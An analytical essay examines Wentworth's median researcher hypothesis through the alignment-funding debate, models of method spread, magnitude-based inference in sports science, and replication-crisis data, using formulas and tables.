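# The Median Researcher Problem: do a field's ordinary members set its standards?

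## What Wentworth claims, and the funding dispute it came from

The median researcher problem is John Wentworth's hypothesis that the ideas and methods a research field takes up depend mostly on its middling researchers and much less on its best ones. Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), made the argument in 2023 during a dispute about whether governments should fund alignment research, and devoted a short post to it in 2024. Both appeared on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. If Wentworth is right, a field can keep using flawed methods for decades even when some of its members know exactly what is wrong with them.

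### A small invented field

Suppose 100 people study whether the colour of classroom walls affects how well children learn. If we rank them by competence, Wentworth's "median researcher" is anyone around fiftieth place. Ten of them understand statistics well. The other ninety learned a few standard tests in graduate school and apply them the way their supervisors did.

One of the ninety compares blue classrooms with white ones on twenty measures, such as spelling, arithmetic and attendance. By convention, the field counts a difference as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If wall colour has no effect and the twenty measures are independent, the probability that at least one reaches significance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Spelling does, so the researcher writes a paper on blue walls and spelling and leaves out the other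 nineteen measures. Statisticians call this p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting only those that reach significance.

The ten good statisticians see the problem and ignore the paper. Of the other ninety, forty like it enough to cite it, teach it or build a study on it. A more careful team publishes a dull paper that finds no effect of wall colour on anything, and the ten statisticians and five other people pass it on. A meme is an idea, finding or practice that people pick up from one another, and its memetic success is how widely people copy it, whether or not it is true. By that measure the blue-wall paper is more successful, 40 to 15. Someone may eventually attempt a replication, which means repeating the study to see whether its result appears again. Nineteen times out of twenty the replication will find no spelling effect, but by then the ninety will have trained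 their own students.

The argument doesn't depend on anyone in this field being dishonest, or on the ten statisticians keeping quiet. However loudly they complain, they are still only ten people out of a hundred. The arithmetic does assume that each researcher's choice of what to pass on counts about equally, and critics of the claim later attacked that assumption.

### Public money for alignment

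In July 2023 Wentworth published a short note, *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*. For years grantmakers had told him that they had more money than good alignment projects to spend it on. He had since heard in conversations that this had reversed within a month or two, and that the Long-Term Future Fund, which was paying for his own work at the time, could no longer afford all the grants it wanted to make. One applicant commented that Lightspeed Grants, a funding round with $5 million to give out, had drawn 600 applicants asking for about $150 million in total.

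Another reader asked about government funding, since people seemed to be lobbying politicians for regulation but hardly ever for research money. Wentworth replied that he would prefer no funding to public funding. He objected to the incentives that come with public money, and expected them to do particular damage in a field with poor feedback from results. Such feedback is evidence, such as a working machine or a clinical trial, that shows whether research was right.

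The next reply asked him to imagine alignment receiving $100 billion a year and explain how the field could make less progress. The reader argued that even a horribly inefficient system produces more than a group of hobbyists, and that 300 perfectly coordinated people would achieve far less against cancer than the existing large research system does. Two years later, Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by the head of a nonprofit that funds AI safety projects, put spending on safety in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The imagined budget was therefore between 100 and 1,000 times the real one.

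Wentworth reversed the cancer comparison. He imagined cancer research that starts out like the rest of medicine, until a politician declares war on cancer and increases its funding sharply. He looked at a chart of clinical-trial pass rates and estimated by eye that cancer funding could plausibly fall tenfold with little harm, with the pass rate rising to match other areas and patients getting roughly the same benefit. The chart is weak evidence for this, because cancers may simply be harder to treat than most diseases, which would keep the pass rate low at any level of funding. Wentworth himself also noted that research projects do not correspond one to one with trials.

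Wentworth worried less about the wasted money than about what a crowd of new researchers would do to the field's judgement. He argued that the best psychologists knew enough statistics to recognise a bad study but the median psychologist did not, or at least had not ten years earlier, so the discipline filled up with popular findings that failed to replicate. If most of a field does predictably useless work, he argued, its members will develop standards of success unrelated to usefulness, and because established people have careers to defend, those standards will end up working against useful research. He thought this would happen quickly if $100 billion went into alignment. People whose projects were labelled "alignment" but did nothing to solve the problem would soon make up more than 90% of the field, and they would determine which ideas spread and, later, who got grants. The few researchers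 who had worked out the real difficulties for themselves would have to game the funding system to get paid for useful work.

According to Wentworth, cancer research survives this treatment because clinical trials eventually show which drugs work. Alignment has no such test, so he expected useful work there to be much less likely to survive.

One reader objected that the trouble Wentworth described had little to do with governments. It came from the size of the budget and the difficulty of the science, and alignment was still smaller than a modest discipline like linguistics. Wentworth answered that what matters is how well the funder understands the field. In Wentworth's view, the politician in charge of any public programme understands approximately nothing about the field, and will either spend for political reasons or defer to the consensus experts, which leaves the decision to the median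 researcher. Private funders had at least understood the alignment problem well enough to take it seriously before it was fashionable.

A reader who had talked to some of the private funders thought this flattered them. The reader said that most grantmakers in AI safety relied on surface markers rather than examining technical detail, and that spreading the money more evenly would probably do little worse. Universities also support plenty of specialised long-term research that no politician understands. According to *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, people who can assess grants are the scarce resource, and without them millions of dollars go unspent for another year. A commenter there was baffled by this and offered to name five organisations that could absorb another $10 million. If good judges are scarce at today's level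 of funding, a hundred billion dollars from any source would overwhelm them, which supports the reader who blamed the amount of money rather than its source.

One reader raised the most awkward counterexample, machine learning. The field is huge and, as far as the reader knew, runs largely on public money, yet it makes good progress. The reader offered two possible reasons. Experiments quickly show whether a method works, and the top conferences reject most papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest, accepts about a quarter. Perhaps Wentworth's worry applied to theoretical alignment work and much less to empirical work such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model.

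Wentworth did not discuss machine learning itself. He said of empirical alignment research that the dangerous parts of the problem lack good feedback. People hardly need research to stop a failure they can see coming, he argued, and the failures that might kill everyone are the ones that give no early signal. A field that favours work with good feedback will therefore end up streetlighting, or working on problems because they are easy to make progress on rather than because they matter most. He allowed that interpretability could still lay foundations for the hard parts.

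He also conceded that a large part of his opposition to public funding came from a different fear, that the money would speed up research on making AI more powerful. Leaving that aside, he was confident only that a large amount of indiscriminate funding would do at least ten times less good than simple multiplication suggests, and he was unsure whether the net effect would be good or bad. So the median researcher argument by itself supported expecting much less good from public money, but not his preference for having none.

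Someone then asked him to name one kind of alignment research that would not have happened under public funding. Wentworth called this the wrong question and told a story. A farmer catches a leprechaun, who buys his freedom by showing the farmer which tree his gold is buried under. The farmer ties a ribbon to the trunk, makes the leprechaun promise to leave it alone, and goes home for a shovel. When he comes back, every tree in the forest has a ribbon. The gold is still there, but he can't find it. In the same way, good research may well get funded and still be lost, because nobody can pick it out and it spreads no better than the rest. Wentworth added that a little bad research is harmless. It starts to matter when competent researchers can no longer find each other, when newcomers mostly learn the bad kind, or when an outsider who consults an expert at random will usually get bad advice.

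His opponent asked whether he had "more than an anecdotal leprechaun" and proposed a simpler theory, that a field's output of good research depends on how much feedback it gets from reality, who joined it early on, and how many secure paid posts it has. The opponent argued that the source of funding doesn't affect the feedback, and that nobody had shown it much affects who joins. As evidence that secure posts help, the opponent cited France, which has an unusual number of permanent academic positions for its population, all publicly funded. By the opponent's count, French mathematicians had won 13 of 66 Fields medals, against 15 for the far larger United States. The opponent added that Wentworth's own work looks much more like mathematics than cancer research. Wentworth replied that he had enjoyed the sarcasm and would probably not continue the discussion.

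Another participant answered in his place that anyone with the training can follow a mathematical proof and be sure it holds, while the mathematics in an alignment paper may be flawless and have no connection to reality. This seems right to me about the examples, French mathematics and machine learning. They are decent evidence that public money does not ruin a field, but poor evidence about fields where nobody finds out who was right.

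The opponent granted that this might be true and asked whether the argument meant that nobody can tell good alignment research from bad. If people can tell, the opponent asked, why would private funders be better at it than public ones?

### The 2024 post

In a post the following year, Wentworth dropped the funding question but kept the mechanism. He claims that the median researchers in a scientific field, not the most competent ones, mostly determine what spreads there. For example, in a field where the large majority understand statistics and p-hacking poorly, he expects plenty of work to spread widely despite worthless statistics. The most competent people may see the problems, but "it's mostly the median researchers who spread the memes".

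Wentworth offers two pieces of evidence that he describes as weakly in favour of his claim. Both concern the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings, above all in psychology, do not reappear when other researchers repeat the studies. First, people had warned about poor statistical practice well before the crisis, but practice did not change. Second, most of the fields that replicate badly draw students whose average IQ is at least a standard deviation (15 points) below that of students in the fields that replicate well. Whether either fact singles out the median researcher is open to dispute. Wentworth says that defending the claim is not the main purpose of the post, and that he believes it mostly from watching how people handle research and decide what to pass on.

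He is more interested in the implications. One he draws is that a small community of unusually competent people could fairly easily outperform a whole field, because better ideas would win out inside it. He suggests LessWrong as a candidate, and warns that the larger fields may not recognise such a community as a leader.

Some of the argument that followed was about vocabulary. Gareth McCaughan, a mathematician and long-standing LessWrong reader, objected to the post's use of "highly memetic" for work that spreads well. A genetic trait is one passed on through genes, while a trait with high genetic fitness is one that leaves its bearers with more offspring. By the same logic, a memetic idea is any idea people learn from one another, and Wentworth's subject is ideas with high memetic fitness. McCaughan also considered whether "memetic" might mean popular for bad reasons. He ruled this out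 because the post describes work as highly memetic "despite" bad statistics, which implies that work normally becomes popular by being good. Another reader defended the usage, arguing that an idea likely to survive a single retelling is also likely to spread far. Wentworth's 2023 phrase, "memetic success", avoids the problem.

A more substantial objection came from DirectedEvolution, a researcher in academic biomedicine, who argued that bad statistics matter less than Wentworth supposes. In the exchange, preserved in *All of DirectedEvolution's Comments + Replies*, DirectedEvolution says that biomedicine advances by building tools, over years or decades, until the signal is too obvious to miss. Before that point, no amount of statistical skill will yield a result worth acting on. Garrett Baker, defending Wentworth, replied that researchers presumably need such an obvious signal because they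 have to convince the median researcher. Baker added that sharper colleagues could have acted earlier, and that in medicine saving a year saves lives.

DirectedEvolution also described a norm of deferring to a field's best minds, which would put the best researchers back in charge. Baker asked how a field identifies them, since somebody has to judge their work, presumably by the median researcher's standards, and those often mean counting papers and citations. DirectedEvolution answered that people need not judge the work themselves and can defer to whomever their most trusted colleagues defer to. Baker thought that sounded worse than the median researcher problem and closer to groupthink, and DirectedEvolution agreed that it was worse.

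Baker's question also bears on the assumption that everyone's choices count equally. One commenter pointed out that the head of a laboratory decides how everyone in it works, so the median laboratory head may matter more than the median researcher. Another reader, voting against the post in LessWrong's annual review of older posts, called the hypothesis false because influence is concentrated: about a fifth of researchers probably hold four-fifths of it, measured by papers in leading journals or former students who stayed in the field. Influence is very likely that concentrated in most disciplines, which defeats the claim in its literal form. Wentworth is wrong if people join the influential fifth because they are competent. But if editors and hiring committees of middling competence choose them, a weaker version of the claim survives, because the median researcher's standards still govern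 the field indirectly.

A more favourable reviewer gave the post +4 for the importance of its subject and would have given it +9 if Wentworth had argued it better. A sceptical commenter wanted a detailed model of how ideas spread, with falsifiable claims, before believing that LessWrong could do better than academia.

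## How a majority can keep a worse method in use

Wentworth's post doesn't model how a majority can keep a worse method in use, but an earlier paper, *Interdisciplinarity Can Aid the Spread of Better Methods Between Scientific Communities* (Smaldino and O'Connor, 2022), presents a model that comes close to his claim. Smaldino and O'Connor wanted to know why some disciplines keep using methods that others have rejected. In their model, a worse method can persist just because researchers favour work that resembles their own and judge quality imperfectly.

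### Credit and copying

Every researcher in the model uses one of two methods. A study that uses the adequate method adds 1 unit of knowledge on average, and a study that uses the superior method adds 1 + δ. If δ = 1, the superior method adds twice as much knowledge. Other members of the field review each study and give it credit. Credit stands for anything that helps a career, such as an accepted paper, a citation or a job offer. Researchers tend to copy the methods of colleagues who have earned more credit than they have.

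Two numbers, each between 0 and 1, describe the reviewers. Reviewer competence (ω) is how well they can tell a better method from a worse one. Own-method bias (α) is how much weight they give to work that uses the same method as theirs. The credit a study receives is

C = (1 − α)K + αB

where B is 1 if the reviewer uses the same method and 0 otherwise, and K is the reviewer's estimate of quality:

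K = ωx + (1 − ω)x̄

Here x is the true value of the method and x̄ is the average value of the methods in use across the field. Reviewers with ω = 1 see the true value, and reviewers with ω = 0 rate every study as average.

Let p be the share of the field that uses the superior method. A superior study then meets a like-minded reviewer with probability p, and an adequate study does so with probability 1 − p. If we subtract the expected credit of an adequate study from that of a superior one, the average x̄ cancels and leaves

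(1 − α)ωδ + α(2p − 1)

The first term is the reward for quality, which never counts against the superior method. The second is the effect of bias, which is negative whenever fewer than half the field use that method. The superior method gains ground when the sum is positive, which happens when p is above the threshold share

p* = 1/2 − (1 − α)ωδ/(2α)

In the invented field of wall-colour research, only the ten good statisticians use the superior method, so p = 0.1. With δ = 1 and α = ω = 0.5, a superior study earns 0.825 units of credit on average and an adequate one earns 0.975, so colleagues will mostly copy the worse method. If thirty people used the superior method (p = 0.3), it would earn 0.975 against 0.925 and would spread. The threshold is p = 0.25. Lowering ω to 0.2 raises the threshold to 0.4. At α = 1, reviewers care only about whether a study looks like their own work, so the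 threshold is 0.5 and the majority's method wins whatever its quality.

A new method can still spread even when almost no one uses it yet, provided δ is greater than α/((1 − α)ω). At α = 0.5 and ω = 0.5, the new method must be more than three times as good as the old one, and at ω = 0.2, more than six times. Smaldino and O'Connor think improvements this large do occur, and mention PCR, the technique for copying DNA, and fMRI brain scanning. A field like this would occasionally adopt a revolutionary method but miss many modest improvements.

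They checked the algebra by simulating 100 researchers, five of whom started with the better method. At each step, one researcher compared their credit with that of a randomly chosen colleague, and was more likely to switch methods the further behind they were. At the strength of imitation they used, a statistician who trailed a colleague by 0.15 units, as in the wall-colour example, would switch about 82% of the time, while the colleague would switch the other way 18% of the time. The simulations matched the formula closely, and adding random errors to the reviewers' judgements made almost no difference, because these errors favour neither method. An earlier model by the economists George Akerlof and Pascal Michaillat, in which senior academics prefer to give tenure to people who share their paradigm, gave very similar results about bias. The agreement makes the mechanism more credible,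 but it doesn't establish the values of α and ω in any real discipline.

### A statistical method that statisticians rejected

Smaldino and O'Connor's main example comes from sports science, where researchers often look for small improvements in a dozen or so athletes. Conventional tests on so few people rarely reach significance. In 2006 Alan Batterham and Will Hopkins proposed an alternative called magnitude-based inference and distributed it as Excel spreadsheets that people could use without understanding the mathematics. A 2014 paper that used the method reported that rolling on a foam cylinder after exercise reduces soreness and improves vertical jumps. Other researchers have cited the paper hundreds of times, though a later re-analysis cast doubt on many of its claims.

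The user first decides which effects are too small to matter, by default anything under 0.2 standard deviations. The spreadsheet then calculates the chances that the true effect is harmful, trivial or beneficial, and labels a benefit "possible" from 25%, "likely" from 75% and "very likely" from 95%. It gets the chance of benefit by subtracting an ordinary p-value from one. This p-value is the probability of seeing data at least this favourable if the treatment had no worthwhile benefit. A p-value of 0.25 becomes a 75% chance that the treatment works. Lohse, Sainani and colleagues (2020) point out in *Systematic review of the use of “magnitude-based inference” in sports science* that data with a p-value of 0.25 are about as surprising as two heads in two tosses of a coin.

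Lohse and colleagues examined 232 papers that used the method. In studies that compared groups, the median group had ten people. In about 43% of the papers, a "likely" effect was enough to support a claim. In 38%, "possible" was enough, and none required "very likely". With groups of 8 to 15 people, a treatment that does nothing will produce a result labelled at least "likely" 12–22% of the time, and one labelled at least "possible" 22–45% of the time, compared with a conventional false-positive rate of 5%. The median paper also ran 30 tests on its main questions. In a typical design, ten independent tests give an 82% chance of at least one false "likely" effect. Several members of the team had criticised the method before, but their algebra and 200,000 simulated trials gave the same error rates.

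Statisticians had objected from early on. Alan Welsh and Emma Knight had to reconstruct the formulas from the spreadsheets for their 2015 review, *Magnitude-Based Inference*. They found no justification for the claim that researchers could use 30% of the usual sample size, and recommended confidence intervals or a full Bayesian analysis instead.

Sports scientists kept approving papers that used the method anyway. Smaldino and O'Connor see both low competence and bias in this. Many reviewers could not assess the mathematics, and those who used the method themselves were happy to accept it from others. In an episode that comes close to an experiment, Batterham and Hopkins submitted a defence of the method to *Medicine and Science in Sports and Exercise*, a respected journal in the field, and reviewers from statistics rejected it. They then sent it to *Sports Medicine*, where sports scientists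 reviewed and accepted it. According to Smaldino and O'Connor, Hopkins said he had "groomed" those reviewers.

The method's originators, Hopkins and Batterham, have continued to defend it. *The Vindication of Magnitude-Based Inference* (2018) describes it as a recognised form of Bayesian analysis that starts by treating effects of every size as equally plausible. That seems a poor starting point for a field in which most effects are small. When the editor of *Medicine and Science in Sports and Exercise* ordered the rejection of manuscripts using the method, *Advice on the Use of MBI* (2018) suggested that authors submitting there describe their inferences in Bayesian terms. It added that the method's thresholds were more conservative than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's. None of the 232 papers that Lohse and colleagues reviewed had called its approach Bayesian.

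Opinion of the method has since changed. In *Sports Metaresearch* (2025), Warmenhoven, Menaspà and colleagues, most of whom work in sports science, cite it as a well-known example of flawed statistics that escaped expert review. They also say its originators meant well.

The model is better at explaining why such a method survives than how it got started. The threshold p* is never higher than one half, so a worse method should die out if it arrives in a field where most people use a better one. But magnitude-based inference started with two people and spread to hundreds of papers. Smaldino and O'Connor attribute this growth to things their basic model leaves out. The method's spreadsheets were easy to use and turned small studies into publishable results, and their prominent creators promoted them on a website and at conferences.

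### Median, average or elite

Every reviewer in the model has the same competence, bias and influence. The model therefore shows that a majority can hold back a better method, but not whether the median researcher matters more than the best one. It also leaves out p-hacking, which is Wentworth's own example. Papers seldom report p-hacking, so reviewers usually can't judge it, and Smaldino and O'Connor attribute it to the training of the people who do the studies.

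The extensions from here on are my own, not Smaldino and O'Connor's. Suppose competence varies, so that ten researchers have perfect judgement (ω = 1) and the other ninety have ω = 0.2. A study's expected credit depends on the field's average competence, which is 0.28. With δ = 1 and α = 0.5, the threshold falls only from 0.4 to 0.36, so the ten better reviewers barely help. Strictly, then, the mean matters rather than the median. But the two are close in a field where most people are alike, so something like Wentworth's conclusion still holds, provided that everyone's opinion counts equally.

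One commenter on *The Median Researcher Problem*, Wentworth's 2024 post, attacked that condition by arguing that the median voter theorem requires equal votes, which science doesn't have. The theorem applies when a group decides by majority vote between options along a line, such as budget sizes, and each person prefers options closer to their own ideal. The median voter's ideal then beats every alternative. If five people want to spend 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9 million, 3 million wins, because three people prefer it to any larger sum and three prefer it to any smaller one. But if the person who wants 9 million gets five votes, 9 million wins.

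Another difference is that the theorem concerns the person with the middle preference, while Wentworth ranks people by competence. If everyone above a certain level of competence prefers the better method and everyone below it prefers the worse one, the researcher of median competence is on the majority's side and so also has the middle preference.

In some academic decisions, each member does have an equal vote. In *Does the Median Voter Model Explain Departmental Politics?*, a blogger reports from experience that departments generally hire people who match the preferences of their moderate members. If that is typical, moderate members help choose the people who later become influential. But this is one person's impression, and someone with moderate tastes may be an excellent or a terrible researcher.

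We can put the objection about laboratory heads into the model by counting laboratories instead of people and letting ω stand for the competence of their heads. The field then does better only if the heads judge methods better than their staff do. The commenter who raised the objection was not hopeful, because many heads pursue whatever measures the system rewards. Another reader thought heads might feel even more pressure to do so, since their staff need grants and good CVs.

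Influence can also vary from person to person. Suppose a tenth of the field uses the better method, and each of these people has w times the influence of an ordinary member. Together they hold w/(w + 9) of the field's influence. If we put that share in place of p, the better method spreads when w is greater than 9p*/(1 − p*). With δ = 1 this gives:

| Own-method bias (α) | Reviewer competence (ω) | Threshold share (p*) | Influence needed by each user of the better method |
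|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | more than 3 times an ordinary member's |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | more than 6 times |
| 1 | any | 0.5 | more than 9 times |

If the users of the better method also have perfect judgement while everyone else stays at ω = 0.2, the requirement falls from 6 times to 3.6 times, because the influence of these users also raises the average competence of review.

One of Wentworth's critics guessed that influence follows an 80/20 split, which would give each member of the influential fifth 16 times the influence of anyone outside it. That is more than any case in the table requires, but the outcome also depends on who belongs to that fifth. If the 10% of the field who use the better method all belong to it, they hold 40% of the influence, which is enough to pass a threshold of 0.25 but not one of 0.4 or 0.5. If they are spread evenly through the field, they hold 10%,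 the same as if everyone had equal influence. An 80/20 distribution therefore refutes Wentworth only where influence goes mainly to people with better methods.

### What happens when a star dies

The best evidence I know of on how much a field's leading people steer it comes from *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used software that groups papers by topic to find the narrow subfields in which each scientist had recently published, then compared these 3,076 subfields with about 31,000 similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive.

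After a star's death, the number of papers in the subfield by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while the number by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6%. Most of the additional papers came from researchers who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's usual questions but drew on more recent ideas from elsewhere. Their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

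The stars do not seem to have kept outsiders out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on US National Institutes of Health grant review panels, and only three others edited journals. The growth came mostly in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star, so Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. They also found signs that newcomers entered less readily where the star's collaborators held influential positions, but those differences were not always statistically significant.

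This is hard to reconcile with the view that a field's ordinary members decide everything, because one person's presence affected who entered a subfield and which ideas they brought. However, the study gives little reason to hope that influential people will protect good methods. A famous scientist's influence can keep newer approaches out, and in the weighted model a star who uses the worse method raises the number of dissenters needed to displace that method.

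The study isn't a direct test of Wentworth's claim either. Azoulay and colleagues chose their stars by grants, citations, patents, prizes and membership of national academies, many of which depend on peers' opinions. They measured the newcomers' success partly by citations, which reflect how widely findings spread rather than whether they were true. The newcomers did not generally overturn earlier findings, and their total output did not increase, because they wrote fewer papers elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results outside the life sciences, where collaboration may work differently.

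### When everyone can see the result

Another commenter on Wentworth's post doubted that fame or voting has much influence on which methods engineers use. Better engineers build better machines, and a mediocre engineer deciding whom to imitate can see whose machines work. Wentworth's problem would then arise mainly where people need to be good at research to recognise good research. A reader with similar views trusted physics because its theories are put to use after they are published. Satellite navigation depends on corrections from relativity, so people would notice if the theory were badly wrong.

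In the model, visible results mean a high ω. With δ = 1 and α = 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.05 at ω = 0.9 and to zero at ω = 1. Beyond that point, a method more than twice as good as the old one can spread from a handful of users. A third commenter offered an example from machine learning. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton applied neural networks to image recognition when most researchers considered such networks outdated. The idea attracted many more people after it succeeded in ImageNet, a public competition in which programs had to label photographs. Others could judge the method by comparing scores, without having to defer to the three researchers or understand their reasoning.

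I think this objection succeeds for engineering, and it also shows that ω combines the skill of the reviewers with the difficulty of the subject. Smaldino and O'Connor say that researchers find a new method's benefits especially hard to assess when effects are small and data are hard to gather. Two fields with equally competent median researchers could therefore have very different values of ω, and the one with the lower value could keep a bad method for decades.

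Visible outcomes also don't always show which method works. Sport has stopwatches and league tables, yet sports scientists used magnitude-based inference for well over a decade. A coach can see who won the race but not whether foam rolling helped, and with ten athletes in a group, the other things that affect their times can hide any small benefit.

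## Does the claim explain the replication crisis?

Wentworth takes both pieces of evidence from the replication crisis. Psychologists did largely ignore early warnings about bad statistics, but it is doubtful that findings replicate more often in fields with more able students. Neither point would show that the median researcher sets a field's standards, because other explanations of the crisis predict the same facts.

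### What failed to replicate

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments in which people seemed to sense future events. Other teams repeated the work and found no effect. Replication projects then tested more ordinary findings. *Pandora's Box*, a short review of three of these projects, reports that 39% of studies from top psychology journals replicated, as did 61% of 18 economics studies and 62% of 21 studies from *Nature* and *Science*. Cancer biologists repeated 50 experiments on animals and human cells, and fewer than half of the results replicated, according to The New York Times (2026).

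The largest project so far is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) describes its replications of 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Of these, 49.3% succeeded, meaning they found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

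Some decline was inevitable because the team chose only positive results to repeat. A single failed replication also doesn't prove the original wrong. But the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one first reported, so small samples can't explain most of the failures.

### Decades of warnings

The warnings go back at least to 1959, when Theodore Sterling pointed out that fields relying on significance tests seldom publish null results, so researchers who haven't heard of a failed study may repeat it until chance produces a significant result. In 1962 the psychologist Jacob Cohen criticised the low statistical power of psychology experiments. Power is the probability that a study detects a real effect. If a treatment raises scores by 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment needs about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting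 it. With 80 people in each group, the chance is about 24%. When studies miss most true effects, false positives make up a larger share of the significant results.

In 1989 Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer looked for an improvement in statistical power since Cohen's paper and found none. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, examined 44 reviews of papers published between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations was 0.24, with no upward trend.

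So Wentworth is right that the warnings changed little, at least on statistical power. But Smaldino and McElreath describe Cohen's paper as highly cited, so the warning spread well, contrary to Wentworth's account, and psychologists still went on running small studies. People can cite a paper without understanding it, but something besides ignorance of the problem seems to have kept the old practice going.

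Gelman and Vazire (2021), in *Why Did It Take So Many Decades for the Behavioral Sciences…*, give what they call a speculative explanation for why the field was slow to recognise a crisis in its methods. Successful researchers were earning publications and honours, so they had little reason to change. Critics mostly told people what not to do, which is hard to act on. Psychology was also making real progress in areas such as cognitive behavioural therapy, so its statistics seemed good enough.

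Around 2010, sceptics who had previously found one or two allies in their own department became able to find many more on social media. Researchers could also now share data easily and run some kinds of replication cheaply. Popular books had increased demand for striking findings, which may have made some subfields worse. Then Bem's paper appeared, and in the same year Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn showed how flexible analysis can make almost anything look statistically significant.

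Part of this history supports Wentworth. The early critics included some of the field's leading researchers, and for decades they could not change its habits. Reform began when dissatisfied psychologists at all levels, many of them junior, joined in. However, Gelman and Vazire don't suggest that the median psychologist suddenly got better at statistics. The critics became better connected, which matters because Wentworth argued in 2023 that bad research does harm when competent people can't find each other. The 2024 post leaves out this condition.

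It is also unclear how much the reforms had achieved by 2018. The SCORE replications showed no significant variation by year of publication.

### Do fields with abler students replicate better?

Wentworth gives no figures for his claim that students in badly replicating fields have average IQs at least 15 points lower. The early replication projects seemed to fit it, because economics had a higher replication rate than psychology and its students tend to do better on tests of quantitative reasoning. But the economics rate came from only 18 studies, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 36% to 83%.

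Many researchers expected the same pattern. In August 2019 Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2020), in *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*, asked 226 volunteers, most of them academics, to predict the results of SCORE. Their average forecast for the overall rate was 49%, which was almost exactly right. Their forecasts for individual fields were much worse:

| Field | Papers replicated | Average forecast | Actual success rate |
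|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 13 | 42% | 63.1% |
| Political science | 15 | 49% | 52.0% |
| Sociology and criminology | 18 | 45% | 51.1% |
| Psychology | 58 | 42% | 49.0% |
| Business | 36 | 43% | 47.2% |
| Economics | 24 | 58% | 42.5% |

Economics was predicted to come first but came last, and education was predicted to come joint last but came first. Chance could easily produce differences this large (p = 0.76), so they don't show that able students make a field worse. But if ability were the main influence on replication, economics would probably have done better than education.

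Cancer biology is also hard to fit into Wentworth's pattern, since it isn't known for attracting weak students. A further hint comes from *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether published results survive other reasonable analyses of the same data. It found no correlation between robustness and the authors' characteristics, though these are only a rough guide to skill.

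SCORE didn't cover physics or chemistry, where Wentworth's comparison may look better. But those fields differ from psychology in much more than their students. One commenter on his post argued that the subject matter might explain both who enters a field and how well its results replicate. Topics that produce exciting claims and are hard to check may attract less rigorous students, and results on those topics would replicate badly whoever studied them.

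Even a perfect correlation between a field's average ability and its replication rate would not show that the median researcher is responsible. Suppose the average IQ is 115 in one field and 130 in another, with a standard deviation of 15 in both. About 1% of the first field and 9% of the second will be above 150. The second field has a better median researcher, but it also has nine times the proportion of exceptional ones, so it should do better whichever group decides what spreads. A reader made this objection on LessWrong, and another agreed after first asking why it mattered. To separate the two explanations, we would need to compare fields with similar medians but different proportions of exceptional researchers.

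### How honest labs drift towards bad methods

Smaldino and McElreath blame the rewards for publishing. They model 100 laboratories that never cheat and never deliberately adjust their methods to get ahead. Each lab has a power W, here the probability that its whole way of working gives a positive result when a hypothesis is true, and an effort e, from 1 to 100, which represents rigour. The false-positive rate is

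f = W/(1 + (1 − W)e)

More effort means fewer false positives but slower work. At each step, a lab begins a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. Only 10% of new hypotheses are true. Journals publish every positive result and no negative ones, except in replications. If we hold W at 0.8 and leave replication out, the formulas give:

| Effort | Chance of starting a study per step | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 steps | Share of papers that are false |
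|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62% | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76% | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 68 | 88% |

After each step, one of the older labs closes and a new one opens. The new lab's founder copies the most successful of ten labs picked at random, with occasional small changes. Because careless labs publish more, founders copy them more often, and average effort falls over the generations until most published findings are false.

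Replication slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In one version of the model, labs earned half as much credit for a replication as for a new result, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had gained by publishing. Replications gradually rose to about 8% of labs' studies, but effort still collapsed. It collapsed even when Smaldino and McElreath fixed the share at 50%. With enough replication, the average careful lab can earn more credit than the average careless one, but a few careless labs always escape detection and earn the most. Since founders copy only the top performers, careless methods spread.

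This model produces the crisis without giving the median researcher any special role. The most successful labs have the influence, and methods get worse because a lab's success depends on how many papers it publishes. The model also explains why Cohen's readers could agree with him and carry on as before.

Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, dispute that the decline is inevitable. In their version, a lab can also use effort to choose better hypotheses, by studying earlier work or building a theory. The probability that a hypothesis is true is

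(b₀ + b₁(e − 1))/e

In the main example, b₀ = 0.01 and b₁ = 0.25, so a lab that makes the minimum effort (e = 1) picks a true hypothesis 1% of the time, and a lab at e = 10 does so about 23% of the time.

The field can now settle into either of two stable states, one with careful labs and few false positives, the other with careless labs and many false positives. In the careful state, a lab that cuts its effort tests more false hypotheses. It is still rigorous enough to reject most of them, so it has fewer positive results to publish. If every lab can get good hypotheses without effort, this penalty disappears and methods decline as before.

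Stewart and Plotkin agree that replication alone can't make a field reliable, though it can help one that also has useful theory. Their result suggests why some competitive fields remain reliable. It doesn't obviously explain economics, which has more formal theory than the other fields in SCORE but did no better. An elaborate theory may still be poor at picking out true hypotheses, however.

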